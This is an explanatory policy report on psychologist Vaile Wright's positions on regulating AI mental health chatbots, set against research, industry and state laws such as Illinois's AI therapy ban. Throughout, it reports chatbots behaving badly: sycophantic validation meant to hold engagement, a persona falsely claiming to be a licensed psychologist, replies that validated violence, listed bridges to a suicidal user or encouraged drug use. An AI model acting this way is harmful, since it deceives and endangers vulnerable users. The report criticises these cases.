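# Vaile Wright's views on regulating AI mental health tools, including state bans

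## Who Vaile Wright is and which chatbots the rules miss

Vaile Wright is a licensed psychologist and the first senior director for health care innovation at the American Psychological Association (APA), which has more than 173,000 members and affiliates. In 2025 and early 2026 she spoke for the APA on how government should regulate the chatbots that people use for mental health. These include products designed to offer emotional support and others, such as ChatGPT, that people confide in even though they were not designed for it. Wright argues that most of these chatbots reach the public without any safety check, and she wants federal law to change that. Meanwhile, some states, including Illinois, have banned AI therapy.

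The latest dated evidence that she holds the post is from January 14, 2026, when she spoke on a panel under that title, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*. News searches up to late 2026 found no later statement by her and no sign that she has left, though they can't rule out either. Her House testimony and her slides for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that reviews medicines and medical devices, set out the position of the American Psychological Association (APA), while in interviews she also draws on her own training as a therapist. On the slides she declared no personal or professional interests, but Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are founding supporters of her employer's Center for Behavioral Science and AI, according to a notice on the APA's *Editorial Fellow* page.

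### Three kinds of chatbot

Products that look alike on a phone can have very different legal standing. Wright (2025) sorted consumer chatbots into three kinds in *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, her slides for an FDA advisory committee that met on November 6.

Makers of one kind claim that it diagnoses, treats or cures a mental disorder, and they have to show the FDA that it is safe and that it works. Wright knew of no AI chatbot that had met this requirement by November 2025, though she expected some soon. The closest products already on the market are digital therapeutics, programs that deliver a tested psychological treatment for a named condition such as insomnia, ADHD or a substance use disorder. Patients need a prescription or an order from a licensed provider to get one. In written testimony to a House health subcommittee on September 3, 2025, Wright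 (2025) called digital therapeutics "a responsible pathway for innovation" and suggested that AI tools might follow the same route.

Makers of wellness chatbots offer help with stress or emotional well-being but make no medical claims, and the chatbots vary in quality. Wright gave Woebot as a good example. Subject experts developed it from evidence-based theories, and it did not use generative AI. She called others less transparent and named Sonia, which uses generative AI.

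Her last group consists of chatbots that weren't designed for mental health. It includes general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and companion chatbots, such as those on Character.AI, which play a friend, a partner or a character. As far as Wright knew, little or no evidence supported these products, and their makers had sought little expert advice and did little monitoring after release.

That last group includes both general-purpose chatbots and companion personas. Users bring their problems to ChatGPT, which answers questions about anything, while a companion persona can invite the user to confide. In testimony, Wright described a Character.AI persona that presented itself as a "psychologist" and had engaged in more than 4.9 million chats. Both kinds of product are in the same position for the FDA's purposes because neither comes with a claim to treat anyone.

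### How fine print keeps a product outside FDA review

Whether the FDA reviews a product depends largely on its intended use, meaning what the maker says it is for. If a company says its chatbot treats depression, it has described a medical device, and the FDA can ask for evidence. The company can instead sell the same chatbot as a wellness app with a disclaimer. In *Why ChatGPT Shouldn’t Be Your Therapist*, a 2025 interview in Scientific American, Wright paraphrased the usual wording: "We do not treat or provide an intervention for mental health conditions." The company is then making no medical claim, so the FDA does not review the app, and the company does not have to show even a minimal level of safety or effectiveness. HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy, does not cover the app either.

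The FDA's requirements depend on what a maker advertises, not on how people use the app. Two makers could run the same model with the same instructions, with one advertising a treatment for panic disorder and the other a way to feel calm. Someone who has panic attacks could have the same conversation with both apps, but only the first maker would have to give the FDA evidence. Some companies even advertise "AI therapy" without being licensed to provide therapy. Wright said that many such apps operate in "a gray space".

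The FDA can also choose not to apply its device requirements to products it considers low risk, a practice called enforcement discretion. In her slides, Wright asks for clearer guidance on whether the agency or the company decides that a product qualifies. General-purpose chatbots hardly need either way around the requirements, since their makers never claimed a medical purpose.

The rule still has a sensible basis. If actual use determined what counts as a medical device, a search engine or a self-help book would become one once enough anxious people relied on it, and Wright describes chatbots as the next step after both. But unlike either, a chatbot answers the particular person for as long as that person keeps typing, and can agree with whatever he or she has just written. In her slides, Wright urges policymakers to address the "critical discrepancy" between what makers say these tools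 are for and how people use them. The slides do not cover the difficult question of how much use, or what kind, should bring a general-purpose product under review.

Wright calls wellness, general-purpose and companion chatbots "unregulated", meaning that no health agency has checked them. Consumer protection law still applies, which is why the APA could ask the Federal Trade Commission to investigate chatbots that pose as therapists.

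### Holding attention and giving therapy

Wright traces the harm to the business model. She told Scientific American that companies code these chatbots to be unconditionally validating, "almost to the point of sycophancy", to keep people on the platform for as long as possible. This may only irritate a user who wants help with a cover letter, but when a vulnerable user voices a harmful thought, the chatbot reinforces it. Therapists also validate people, Wright said, but their job includes pointing out unhealthy patterns and helping people change them. She made the same point at the January 2026 panel, saying that constant validation "feels very good" but "is not therapy".

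Her House testimony includes an example from a lawsuit. In a conversation with a user about the user's parents, a Character.AI chatbot brought up news stories of children who kill their parents after years of abuse and wrote that it could understand a little why this happens.

Wright makes two claims here, one about how chatbots behave and one about why. Her colleagues agree with her about the behavior. In Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, from June 2026, the APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, criticized chatbots' sycophancy, and its senior science adviser, Mitch Prinstein, said that therapy "naturally involves gentle friction". Both work with Wright, so their agreement is closer to a restatement than to a second opinion. Marie Bragg, a psychologist at NYU Langone Health who had no part in the APA's work, made the point about motive, saying that a platform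 optimized for engagement is not optimized for patient care. That claim is plausible, but it is an inference from how the companies make money, and Wright offered no direct evidence in the interview of how they design their models.

"Unconditionally" probably goes too far as well. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes researchers who scored a chatbot's therapy sessions with a scale meant for human therapists. The chatbot showed remarkable empathy but struggled to adapt techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy to the individual user, which is a different failing from endless agreement. Another 2026 paper, *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, raises the possibility that general-purpose models also interpret a person's situation and invite reflection, in addition to reassuring them.

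The APA's 2026 guide for the public also implies that chatbots can do more than agree, since it suggests prompting them to challenge your thinking. The problem may be less their abilities than their default behavior. A person in distress is unlikely to ask a chatbot for a challenge, but a company can change the default, and a regulator could require it to.

### Why people turn to chatbots anyway

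Wright does not want these tools to disappear. She told Scientific American that the United States has "a broken system" in which mental health care is hard to get, partly because there are too few providers and partly because many have reasons not to take insurance. Her FDA slides list low reimbursement and a heavy administrative burden as those reasons. The slides also include federal projections that there will be too few behavioral health providers to meet demand through 2037.

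According to two other figures on the slides, one in five US adults has a mental illness each year, and "only 20%" of adults received any treatment in 2020. If both percentages refer to all adults, as the wording suggests, they are equal and don't by themselves show a gap between need and treatment. The workforce projection is better evidence for the argument.

Wright suggests that chatbots could help someone on the verge of a panic attack at two in the morning, when they cannot reach a therapist even if they have one, by reminding them of the techniques that calm them down. A shy teenager could also use one to rehearse how to approach new friends at school before doing it in person. Ordinary wellness apps have not filled this role because, as Wright noted, most people who download one use it once and abandon it. People keep using chatbots because the conversation feels like a real exchange.

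Her position is harder to hold than it first sounds, because the engagement she blames for the harm is also what the safer apps lack. When her interviewer suggested that a more flexible chatbot is also harder to control, Wright agreed that there is "absolutely" a tension. She hopes for a chatbot that experts help create, researchers test rigorously and, ideally, the FDA regulates. Her example was Dartmouth College's Therabot. According to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), it was the first mental health chatbot built on generative AI to produce clinical results in a published trial. Therabot was not commercially available when she spoke, and in January 2026 she still said that no clinically validated chatbot existed. Until one does, she asks in her testimony that AI tools augment the work of a qualified professional rather than replace it.

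### How many people do this

One of Wright's FDA slides includes figures that look rather good for chatbots. According to the slide, 48.7% of participants had used language models for psychological support within the past year, 63.4% of users said their mental health had improved, and 9.0% had encountered harmful responses. Wright does not specify on the slide who the participants were.

For *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* (2025), Rousmaniere, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 499 US adults in February 2025 through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Everyone in the sample reported an ongoing mental health condition and had already used a language model. The 48.7% therefore applies to this group, not to US adults in general. The published version, *Large language models as mental health resources* (2026), gives the same criteria and percentages.

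The other two percentages come from an even smaller group, the roughly 243 people who had used a model for support. About 154 of them reported improvement, and about 22 reported a harmful or inappropriate response. Most of these responses were factual errors or dismissive replies, but four people said the model had encouraged harmful behavior. Rousmaniere and colleagues put those four at less than 1%, which is their share of the whole sample, but they make up about 1.6% of the people who had sought support.

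The improvement is self-reported, and there was no comparison group, so nobody can say how many would have felt better anyway. Rousmaniere and colleagues concede that surveying only people who use language models probably made the models look better against human therapy. Their results do support Wright on access, since 90% of respondents named accessibility as a main reason for using a model and 70% named affordability.

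Estimates for the wider population are lower. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* compares earlier surveys, including two of about 1,800 US adults each, in which 24% and 35% had used language models for mental health. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) gives the newest figure, reported in November from a study of adults who use generative AI. Nearly a third of them had used it for mental health support. Among those in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half, close to what Rousmaniere and colleagues found among people with a condition. Much of this use involves general-purpose models, which Wright sees as having the least evidence and the least oversight.

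The American Psychological Association (APA) surveyed 1,242 licensed psychologists online between April 9 and 26, 2026, according to its press release *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. More than three-quarters (77%, in Scientific American's report) said their patients were discussing AI in therapy. Some 35% had patients who used AI as an additional mental health professional, and 39% had talked with patients who used it to diagnose themselves.

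These are percentages of psychologists. A psychologist with forty patients counts toward the 77% if one or two of them have brought the subject up, so the figure cannot show how many patients use chatbots. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 36% reported patients who were becoming dependent on one and 15% reported patients who were developing distorted thinking or delusions, but this does not mean that 15% of such patients became delusional. Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, and those with a striking case to report may have been more willing to answer.

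Their opinions are mixed, much like Wright's. While 93% had concerns about certain patients using chatbots, 54% were comfortable with some patients using them, and 40% were optimistic that chatbots will be able to help when no professional is available.

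## The safeguards Wright asks for

Wright expects people to keep using chatbots for support, so most of her requests concern how companies build, label and test them. She made these requests on September 3, 2025, in written testimony for the American Psychological Association and in her answers to the House health subcommittee, and added some details in a 2025 interview with Scientific American.

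Most of Wright's requests are brief. The American Psychological Association (APA) gave more detail two months later in its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025). Wright was one of three staff leads on the advisory, which also had a panel of 15 outside experts, so its recommendations are the APA's and not hers alone. The APA directs many of them at developers and does not ask lawmakers to make those compulsory.

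### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Wright asked Congress to require "persistent, unambiguous disclosure" that the user is interacting with an AI. She hopes this will reduce confusion and over-reliance.

Two experiments from 2026 give little reason to expect much effect on over-reliance. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. One group saw a banner throughout the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." It had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, including trust in the chatbot and interest in using it again. A blunter banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. People who saw it trusted the chatbot a little less and were slightly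 less keen to return, but they were about as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. It rose by only 6.3 when participants also read that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and how. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI, which is probably why the plain label didn't reduce the effect.

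Neither experiment involved teenagers, people in crisis or attachments that had grown over months. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders might even harm isolated users. They point out that many people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them, and that hearing again that their one source of comfort isn't a person could make them lonelier. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

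The case for disclosure is stronger when a user is actually confused, for example because a persona insists that it is a human psychologist. Wright also wants developers to be open about the limits of a chatbot's advice, but this can backfire. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), some participants took a disclaimer about possible errors as a sign of honesty, and one trusted the AI more because of it. The British result suggests that telling users the product's purpose, such as keeping them talking, might work better, though neither experiment tested this on a companion chatbot.

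Wright told the subcommittee that solutions should be "empirically driven, not just us throwing spaghetti at the wall," according to Healthcare Dive. By that standard, just labeling a tool as AI is a weak way to address over-reliance.

### Stopping chatbots from posing as psychologists

Her main example of misrepresentation is the Character.AI "psychologist". It had 4.9 million chats, but probably with far fewer people.

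Wright described the ban she wants in slightly different ways. In her testimony, she asked Congress to prohibit misrepresenting AI as a licensed professional, which can include inventing credentials. She told the subcommittee that chatbots should not be allowed to call themselves "a licensed anything," as quoted in Route Fifty's *Psychology experts call for AI age controls and chatbot tailoring*. In Scientific American, she said companies should not be able to call a chatbot a psychologist or a therapist. The last version covers more, because a ban on false claims to a license might not affect a chatbot that calls itself only a "therapist." Most states do not regulate that word, according to the American Psychological Association.

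Any version of the ban on chatbots posing as professionals would change only what the chatbot calls itself. In the summary of her testimony, Wright wrote as if one chatbot had both posed as a psychologist and appeared to validate a user's violent thoughts. In the body, she attributed the violent message to "a Character.ai chatbot" in a lawsuit and did not link it to the psychologist persona. If that chatbot never claimed to be a professional, the ban would not have applied to it.

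Still, this is the easiest of her requests to defend, because users gain nothing from a false credential and a regulator can find one by reading the chat. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes many chatbot rules, also wants clear standards for AI that offers professional services. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) mentions a lawsuit Pennsylvania announced against Character.AI in May 2026, which alleges that a chatbot was falsely labeled as a licensed mental health professional.

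### What a chatbot should do in a crisis

Wright told Scientific American that a law could require companies to report how often they detected suicidal ideation, as well as any suicide attempts or deaths they knew of. At the hearing, she again asked for audits and for reporting on suicide. In her written testimony, she requested independent validation of safety protocols, particularly for chatbots intended for young people and other vulnerable groups. She did not specify in any of these statements what a chatbot should do when a user writes about wanting to die.

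In its advisory, the American Psychological Association (APA) tells developers that all apps must have crisis response protocols and rigorously tested steps for escalation. When an app detects a risk of suicide or other imminent harm, it must immediately give the user contact details and clickable links for human help, such as the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. Developers must also build in ways to detect and interrupt harmful conversations. The APA did not include a crisis protocol in its recommendations to policymakers, but in 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) asked Congress to require crisis detection, immediate referral and language that calms the situation.

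Reporting would help show the size of the problem. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of weekly users express suicidal planning or intent, which is about a million of its 700 million weekly users. But companies' reports would be hard to compare. A company that was poor at detecting cases would report few and look safe, and many companies would never learn that a user had later attempted suicide.

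A protocol has to cover the whole conversation as well as provide a hotline number. At the hearing, Representative Raul Ruiz asked his colleagues to imagine a clinician who holds up a sign with the number and then keeps discussing how to complete a suicide. He had in mind cases like that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents say ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life.

Ni and Yang warn that ending the conversation also carries a risk. If a chatbot has been warm for an hour and then switches to a scripted refusal, a distressed user may feel rejected and become less willing to seek help. Ni and Yang propose a gradual handover, in which the chatbot would acknowledge the distress, explain that its safety rules limit what it can discuss, and offer a few safe options, such as planning a call to a helpline or drafting a message to a trusted person. It would then help the user choose a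 next step.

This is a hypothesis based on counseling theory and users' accounts, and Ni and Yang did not test it. Some of their sample wording also conflicts with the APA's advice to make chatbots less humanlike. For example, "safe for both of us" suggests that the software is in danger too. But because their concern is about how to write a crisis protocol, the validation Wright requests could address it directly. Testers should check what happens to users after the chatbot refuses, as well as whether it refuses.

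### Protecting minors

Wright said in her opening statement that adolescents are especially susceptible to influence and that systems designed for adults are not necessarily appropriate for them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Lawmakers air concerns about risks of AI chatbots for mental health support*. She asked for age-appropriate safeguards, limits on harmful or inaccurate health content, and protection for adolescents' data. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in its November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025.

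"Children are not just little adults," Wright told the subcommittee. She added that what helps one child may not help another, because children differ in temperament and upbringing as well as age. It is much easier to set an age limit in law than to account for temperament, so her request would probably produce a minimum standard rather than the tailored chatbots she described.

A company also has to know which users are minors, and Wright said better age verification was lacking. ITIF opposes checking every user's age. Children can easily lie about their age, while ID checks force adults to reveal who they are and shut out those without government ID. ITIF would instead have parents mark a device as a child's and require apps that offer age-restricted content to check for that mark.

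This is a good argument against universal ID checks, but Wright did not ask for those in her testimony. ITIF's alternative relies on parents to set the mark, so a teenager whose parents never do would get the adult version. ITIF also describes another method, which OpenAI already uses. OpenAI estimates a user's age from behavior and account details, moves likely minors to a restricted version, and lets adults moved by mistake verify their age with a selfie.

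ITIF's objection to content limits applies more directly to Wright. People disagree about what is "harmful", and a cautious company might stop teenagers from asking about depression or sexuality. The APA acknowledges in its advisory that some young people may have no other private outlet. Limits on inaccurate health advice are easier to justify than limits on whole subjects, but Wright's wording allows both.

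### Making chatbots less addictive

At the hearing, Wright suggested encouraging companies to use less addictive "coding tactics" and to stop treating engagement as the only outcome that matters. In Scientific American, she said a federal law could, among other things, limit such tactics. A company could easily get around a rule against pursuing engagement alone by adding a second target.

Rules about particular features would be easier to enforce. The American Psychological Association recommends that developers limit the chatbot's memory, reduce the traits that make it seem human and prompt users to take breaks. It also asks policymakers to limit features that foster strong emotional dependence, such as displays of empathy meant to increase engagement.

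There is evidence that these choices matter. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that relationship-seeking AI increased users' sadness at the end of conversations by about 6 percentage points and their reliance on the AI by almost 3. These changes are modest, but they come from the AI's behavior, which a company can alter. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, advises letting conversations end naturally and never having the chatbot express jealousy or neediness when a user leaves.

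The same paper favors memory that users control, while the APA wants developers to limit memory. Both approaches have a drawback in a crisis. A chatbot that forgets earlier conversations creates less of an illusion of friendship, but it also cannot connect a user's message with a similar one from the week before.

ITIF rejects the word "addiction" for chatbot use, arguing that the research does not support it. It also opposes mandatory time limits, which children can evade with a second account and may violate the First Amendment. Wright did not ask for time limits in her testimony or in the interview. The APA's break prompts are milder than time limits, but ITIF doesn't want the law to require them either.

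ITIF argues that sycophancy is hard to define and that users like affirming chatbots. The lack of a clear definition is a problem for anyone drafting a law. But users' preference is a poor defense, because earlier experiments that Ibrahim and colleagues cite found that people preferred sycophantic AI even though it made them less willing to repair conflicts. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend changing how the models behave, since warning labels did not undo the influence of sycophantic AI.

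ITIF accepts that some features manipulate children, such as a companion that becomes "sad" when a child fails to log in, and it wants parents to be able to control those features. Parental controls may help families that use them, but they do nothing for lonely adults.

### Independent testing and accountability

Wright asked for rigorous, independent testing across diverse populations before companies deploy AI models widely. Her example was a health care algorithm that used the past cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. It underestimated the risk for some groups because they had historically spent less on care. A tester could find this error by comparing groups, though an individual patient could hardly have noticed it.

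The APA wants outside audits of safety, effectiveness, bias and data security before release, followed by regular human review of a sample of conversations. But it limits the audits to models "intended for wellness or mental health support". The maker of a general-purpose chatbot could say its product isn't intended for that, which is how these products already avoid FDA review. Wright's own request doesn't have this limit. The APA separately asks policymakers to require testing of any AI system that children can use, which would close the gap for minors but not for adults.

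Testing has remained necessary since Wright testified. In November 2026, GAO noted that the FDA had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care and that some companies' guardrails might not work. Wright did not specify what score a chatbot would need to pass, or whether a company would have to repeat the tests after updating its model, which matters a great deal for products that change every few months.

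She also asked for "clear accountability frameworks" for harm from inaccurate or inappropriate advice, but did not say who should be liable or what an injured user would have to prove. ITIF warns that a vague duty to prevent harm would lead companies to block useful conversations about suicide or eating disorders. Companies afraid of lawsuits might also choose the abrupt refusals that worry Ni and Yang. One remedy would be some legal protection for companies that follow a validated crisis protocol, though Wright did not propose this.

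### Keeping conversations private

Wright told Scientific American that chatbots have "absolutely no legal obligation" to protect users' information. This is too sweeping, since consumer protection law can apply when a company breaks its own privacy promises. But her examples are realistic. A court could demand the chat logs, or a data breach could reveal to an employer that someone had discussed their drinking with a chatbot. Therapists can be subpoenaed too, as she acknowledged, but they have to follow confidentiality laws.

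In her testimony, Wright asked for a comprehensive federal privacy law and a right to "mental privacy". That right would cover signals such as eye movements or brain activity, from which AI might infer a person's mental state without the person knowingly disclosing it. Most chatbot users type out how they feel, so they would depend mainly on the general privacy law. The APA's advisory gives more concrete terms for that law, which would make the most protective settings the default and bar companies from selling personal data from conversations with AI.

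Privacy can also conflict with her other requests. Human reviewers cannot audit a sample of conversations without reading what people wrote in confidence, so a law would need rules on removing names and limiting access.

### A 15-year-old at one in the morning

Suppose a 15-year-old boy has talked to a companion chatbot every night for two months. At one in the morning, he writes that he does not want to live anymore.

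Independent testers could have simulated long conversations with a suicidal teenager, and the company could have fixed dangerous replies before releasing the app. Protections for minors would help a teenage user only if the company knew his age. If he entered a false birth date and nobody marked his phone as a child's, he might be using the adult version.

During the two months before that night, design limits would have made the chatbot suggest breaks and let him leave without acting hurt, so he might have depended on it less. The AI notice at the top of the screen would probably change little, because he already knows what he is talking to. The ban on misrepresentation would not apply if the persona plays a friend, but it would if he asked whether the chatbot was qualified to help and it claimed to be a psychologist.

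His message would add one case to the company's report on suicidal ideation, which might influence policy later but would not help him that night. Under a protocol like the APA's, the chatbot would immediately show him the 988 number and a link, and interrupt any discussion that encouraged self-harm. If Ni and Yang are right, it should also help him decide whom to contact before it drops the subject. Neither Wright nor the APA says the company must alert a parent, so he would still have to call for help himself.

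Privacy law could stop the company from selling what he wrote. If the chatbot had encouraged him to hurt himself, an accountability law might give his family a claim, but whether it succeeded would depend on terms Wright left open.

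## What Wright said about Illinois and other state bans

Wright's requests would let companies keep offering chatbots for emotional support if they followed certain rules. Illinois adopted a stricter law in August 2025, banning AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. In the statements found for this report, Wright neither endorsed nor opposed the ban. Her main comment was that it does not cover ChatGPT and Character.AI, which people use for support anyway.

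### The 2025 laws in four states

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on August 1, 2025, bars individuals and companies from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy broadly, as any service to diagnose, treat or "improve" someone's mental or behavioral health. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, depending partly on the harm. The act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and publicly available self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy.

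The act also limits what therapists can do with AI. They can use it for scheduling, billing and client records, though a client must agree in writing before AI helps with a session that the therapist records or transcribes. They cannot let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect emotions, and they must approve any treatment plan it drafts.

Nevada had passed a similar ban in June. It covers AI systems programmed to provide services that would count as professional mental health care "if provided by a natural person", according to DLA Piper's *A legislative and enforcement outlook for mental health chatbots* (2025). It also bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide such care. Lopopolo's *U.S. states are all over the map* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $15,000 per violation and adds that the ban extends to the mental health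 work of school counselors, psychologists and social workers.

Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates them. According to Lopopolo, the chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first use, again when a user returns after a week away, and whenever the user asks. The company cannot sell users' health details or choose advertisements based on what they type. If the company files a thorough safety policy with the state, it gains protection against claims that it practiced therapy without a license.

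New York's rules, in force since November 5, 2025, apply to companion chatbots. Operators must detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and direct the user to a crisis service. The chatbot must remind users that it is not human at the start of each session and every three hours after that. The attorney general can fine operators $15,000 a day.

### Her comments in order

Before Illinois' ban was signed, Wright said that "any licensed profession should be protected from misrepresentation." Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist*, a story about the signing, quoted the remark right after a supporter's defense of the law, but noted that she had made it "earlier this year". Without that date, the quotation reads as a reaction to the ban. She was talking about false claims to expertise. Her remark leaves open whether she would forbid a chatbot from offering therapy if it admitted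 that it was software with no license.

Later in August 2025, Wright spoke to the Washington Post for a report that the Daily Herald carried as *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots*. She said that even if states cracked down on AI advertised as therapy, she saw no way to stop people from using chatbots for emotional support, which she called "a very human thing to do". The same report described a Stanford study in which researchers told chatbots they had just lost their jobs and asked about tall bridges in New York. Several simply listed bridges, which Wright called "the opposite of what therapists do".

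Wright criticized such bans most directly in September 2025, in Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy*. She said bans like Illinois's don't address people's use of platforms such as ChatGPT and Character.AI for mental health support. Their makers promise company and help with loneliness, but state in the fine print, in her paraphrase, "We are not a therapeutic aid." The same kind of disclaimer helps keep products outside FDA review. Wright also expected the states' "patchwork approach" to continue and said she would prefer federal rules.

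She had told Congress that month that AI should "augment, not replace" a clinician's judgment. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers advance new limits on mental health chatbots* (2025) quoted this remark in December when covering states that were copying Illinois, but it was not a new comment on their bills. The remark also does not show what she thought of the ban, since both supporters of the Illinois act and therapists who think it allows too little AI could agree with it.

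Searches found no later comment by Wright on state bans, and none at all on the laws that states passed in 2026.

### How four products fare

Wright criticizes the ban for not covering products people actually use. The act's wording mostly supports her criticism, but it also creates a problem she did not mention.

A chatbot that calls itself a licensed therapist is the clearest violation, because it offers therapy and no licensed person conducts it. The Stanford researcher Jared Moore told the Washington Post that people shouldn't be able to find such a "licensed" bot in ChatGPT's store. But states may not need a new ban for this. In May 2026, Pennsylvania, which had no AI therapy law, used its existing Medical Practice Act to sue Character.AI for practicing medicine without a license. According to Lopopolo, a state investigator posing as a patient had found a chatbot named "Emilie" that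 claimed to be a psychiatrist in Pennsylvania, gave a license number that the state considers invalid, and offered to assess whether medication might help.

The app Ash is a less obvious case because its maker advertised it as the "first AI designed for therapy" but added disclaimers that it was not a replacement, Axios reported. Soon after the signing, the maker stopped people in Illinois from creating a profile and told them that the state was still "figuring out how to set policies around services like Ash." The law kept the product off the market there without a fine. Whether this protected anyone depends on what those people did instead. Some may have found a human therapist and others may have used ChatGPT, but the reports on Ash's withdrawal give no figures.

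The ban may not cover ChatGPT, even though many users believe that it improves their mental health. The act covers services "provided to" improve mental health, which suggests that the provider's purpose matters, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT as therapy. The exemption for self-help materials might also apply, though the act does not specify whether a chatbot can be one. Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, reached much the same conclusion as Wright. In *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain* (Rinehart, 2025), he called products like ChatGPT a "regulatory blind spot". Days after the signing, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions, but the act did not require this.

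Utah's more permissive law has a similar gap, because it covers only chatbots that a reasonable user would think offer therapy. So the gap comes more from how both states define what they regulate than from the decision to ban. A company that sells an app as therapy has to comply or leave, but one that says its app isn't therapy can probably stay, even if its users have the same conversations.

The last product is one Wright hopes for. She told Marketplace that she foresees chatbots that are "rigorously tested" and "co-created with experts", with humans monitoring the conversations. The Illinois act has no exception for FDA clearance. Even if such a chatbot did well in a large trial and the FDA cleared it, a company could not offer it directly to patients, because no licensed professional would be conducting the therapy. A therapist could not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients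 either. Human monitoring probably would not be enough, since the AI would still be talking to the client. By Wright's own standards, then, the act is too broad because it would block a well-tested chatbot, even though it is also too narrow to reach ChatGPT.

Others have made the second objection explicitly. R Street's *Mental Health Professionals Should Oversee AI, Not Face Sanctions for Doing So* argues that the act shuts out the professionals who could make these tools safer. In IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, the law professor said the ban made sense for patient safety but could slow down useful tools. She said some companies might skip Illinois, while others might work with licensed professionals instead of selling directly to consumers. A later bill in the Illinois General Assembly would create a limited exemption for clinical research, but its outcome is unclear.

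### Why supporters wanted a ban

The Illinois ban began with complaints from social workers, who asked Bob Morgan, the state representative who drafted the bill, to look into AI therapy bots. Morgan told Marketplace that he heard "story after story" of bad and sometimes dangerous advice. One therapist described a chatbot that encouraged someone with an addiction to use more drugs, on the grounds that it felt good.

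Kyle Hillman, legislative director of the National Association of Social Workers, compared the chatbots to someone who opens a corner shop and claims to be a clinical social worker. He told Axios that the state would quickly shut that person down, yet it was letting an algorithm work unregulated. This is a good argument against products sold as therapy, because it applies the same standard to companies as to people. It is weaker against ChatGPT, because nobody needs a license to comfort a friend or explain what depression is. Rinehart points out that a single chatbot conversation can do both of these things and also give unlicensed medical advice.

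Mario Treto Jr. heads the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR), which enforces the act. In IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), he said that people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals", and the department wrote that the law would also protect the jobs of the state's behavioral health providers. Rinehart sees economic protectionism in that second aim. He has a point about motive, but a law can protect both jobs and patients, as the licensing of human therapists does.

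Psychologists outside government also welcomed the law. Linda Michaels, who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network, was "delighted", according to MindSite News' *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois* (2025). She wanted to be sure that people who need therapy actually get it. Psychologist Michelle Kalnasy Powell told Marketplace that the ban was a good start but might not go far enough.

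Some of the strongest arguments for regulation involve chatbots that a therapy ban might not cover. Virginia delegate Michelle Maldonado, who was preparing a bill modeled on the Illinois act, told Pluribus News that the consequences were too serious to get wrong, and pointed to recent suicides by teenagers who had used chatbots that weren't designed for therapy. As a reason to legislate, those deaths support Wright's complaint about the Illinois model more than they support copying it.

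### Enforcement by complaint

Illinois relies on complaints to find violations. Treto told the Washington Post that his staff would investigate complaints through the process they already use for licensed and unlicensed professionals. He would not comment on particular products and promised only to judge each case by "the letter of the law". In the same report, Rinehart wondered whether a company could comply just by adding a disclaimer, or whether any chatbot that called itself a therapist would face a penalty.

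Rinehart also asked about meditation apps that teach stress reduction and journaling apps that track moods. Axios reported that the law does not ban wellness apps such as Calm. The exemption for self-help materials supports that interpretation, though a mood journal that responds to each entry with advice would be harder to classify.

Complaints are also a poor way to find harmful chatbots. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's constant agreement has little reason to report it, unlike a client who feels mistreated by a therapist and knows whom to blame. The *Bill Analysis* (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026) of SB 903, a California bill modeled on the Illinois act, offers some evidence of this. The board, which licenses counselors and social workers, reported only a few complaints about AI in therapy over the past year. All three of its examples were about human therapists, including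 one who used AI to write notes after the client had refused consent. The board also warned that if a chatbot offered therapy without naming a profession, it would be unclear which licensing board should act.

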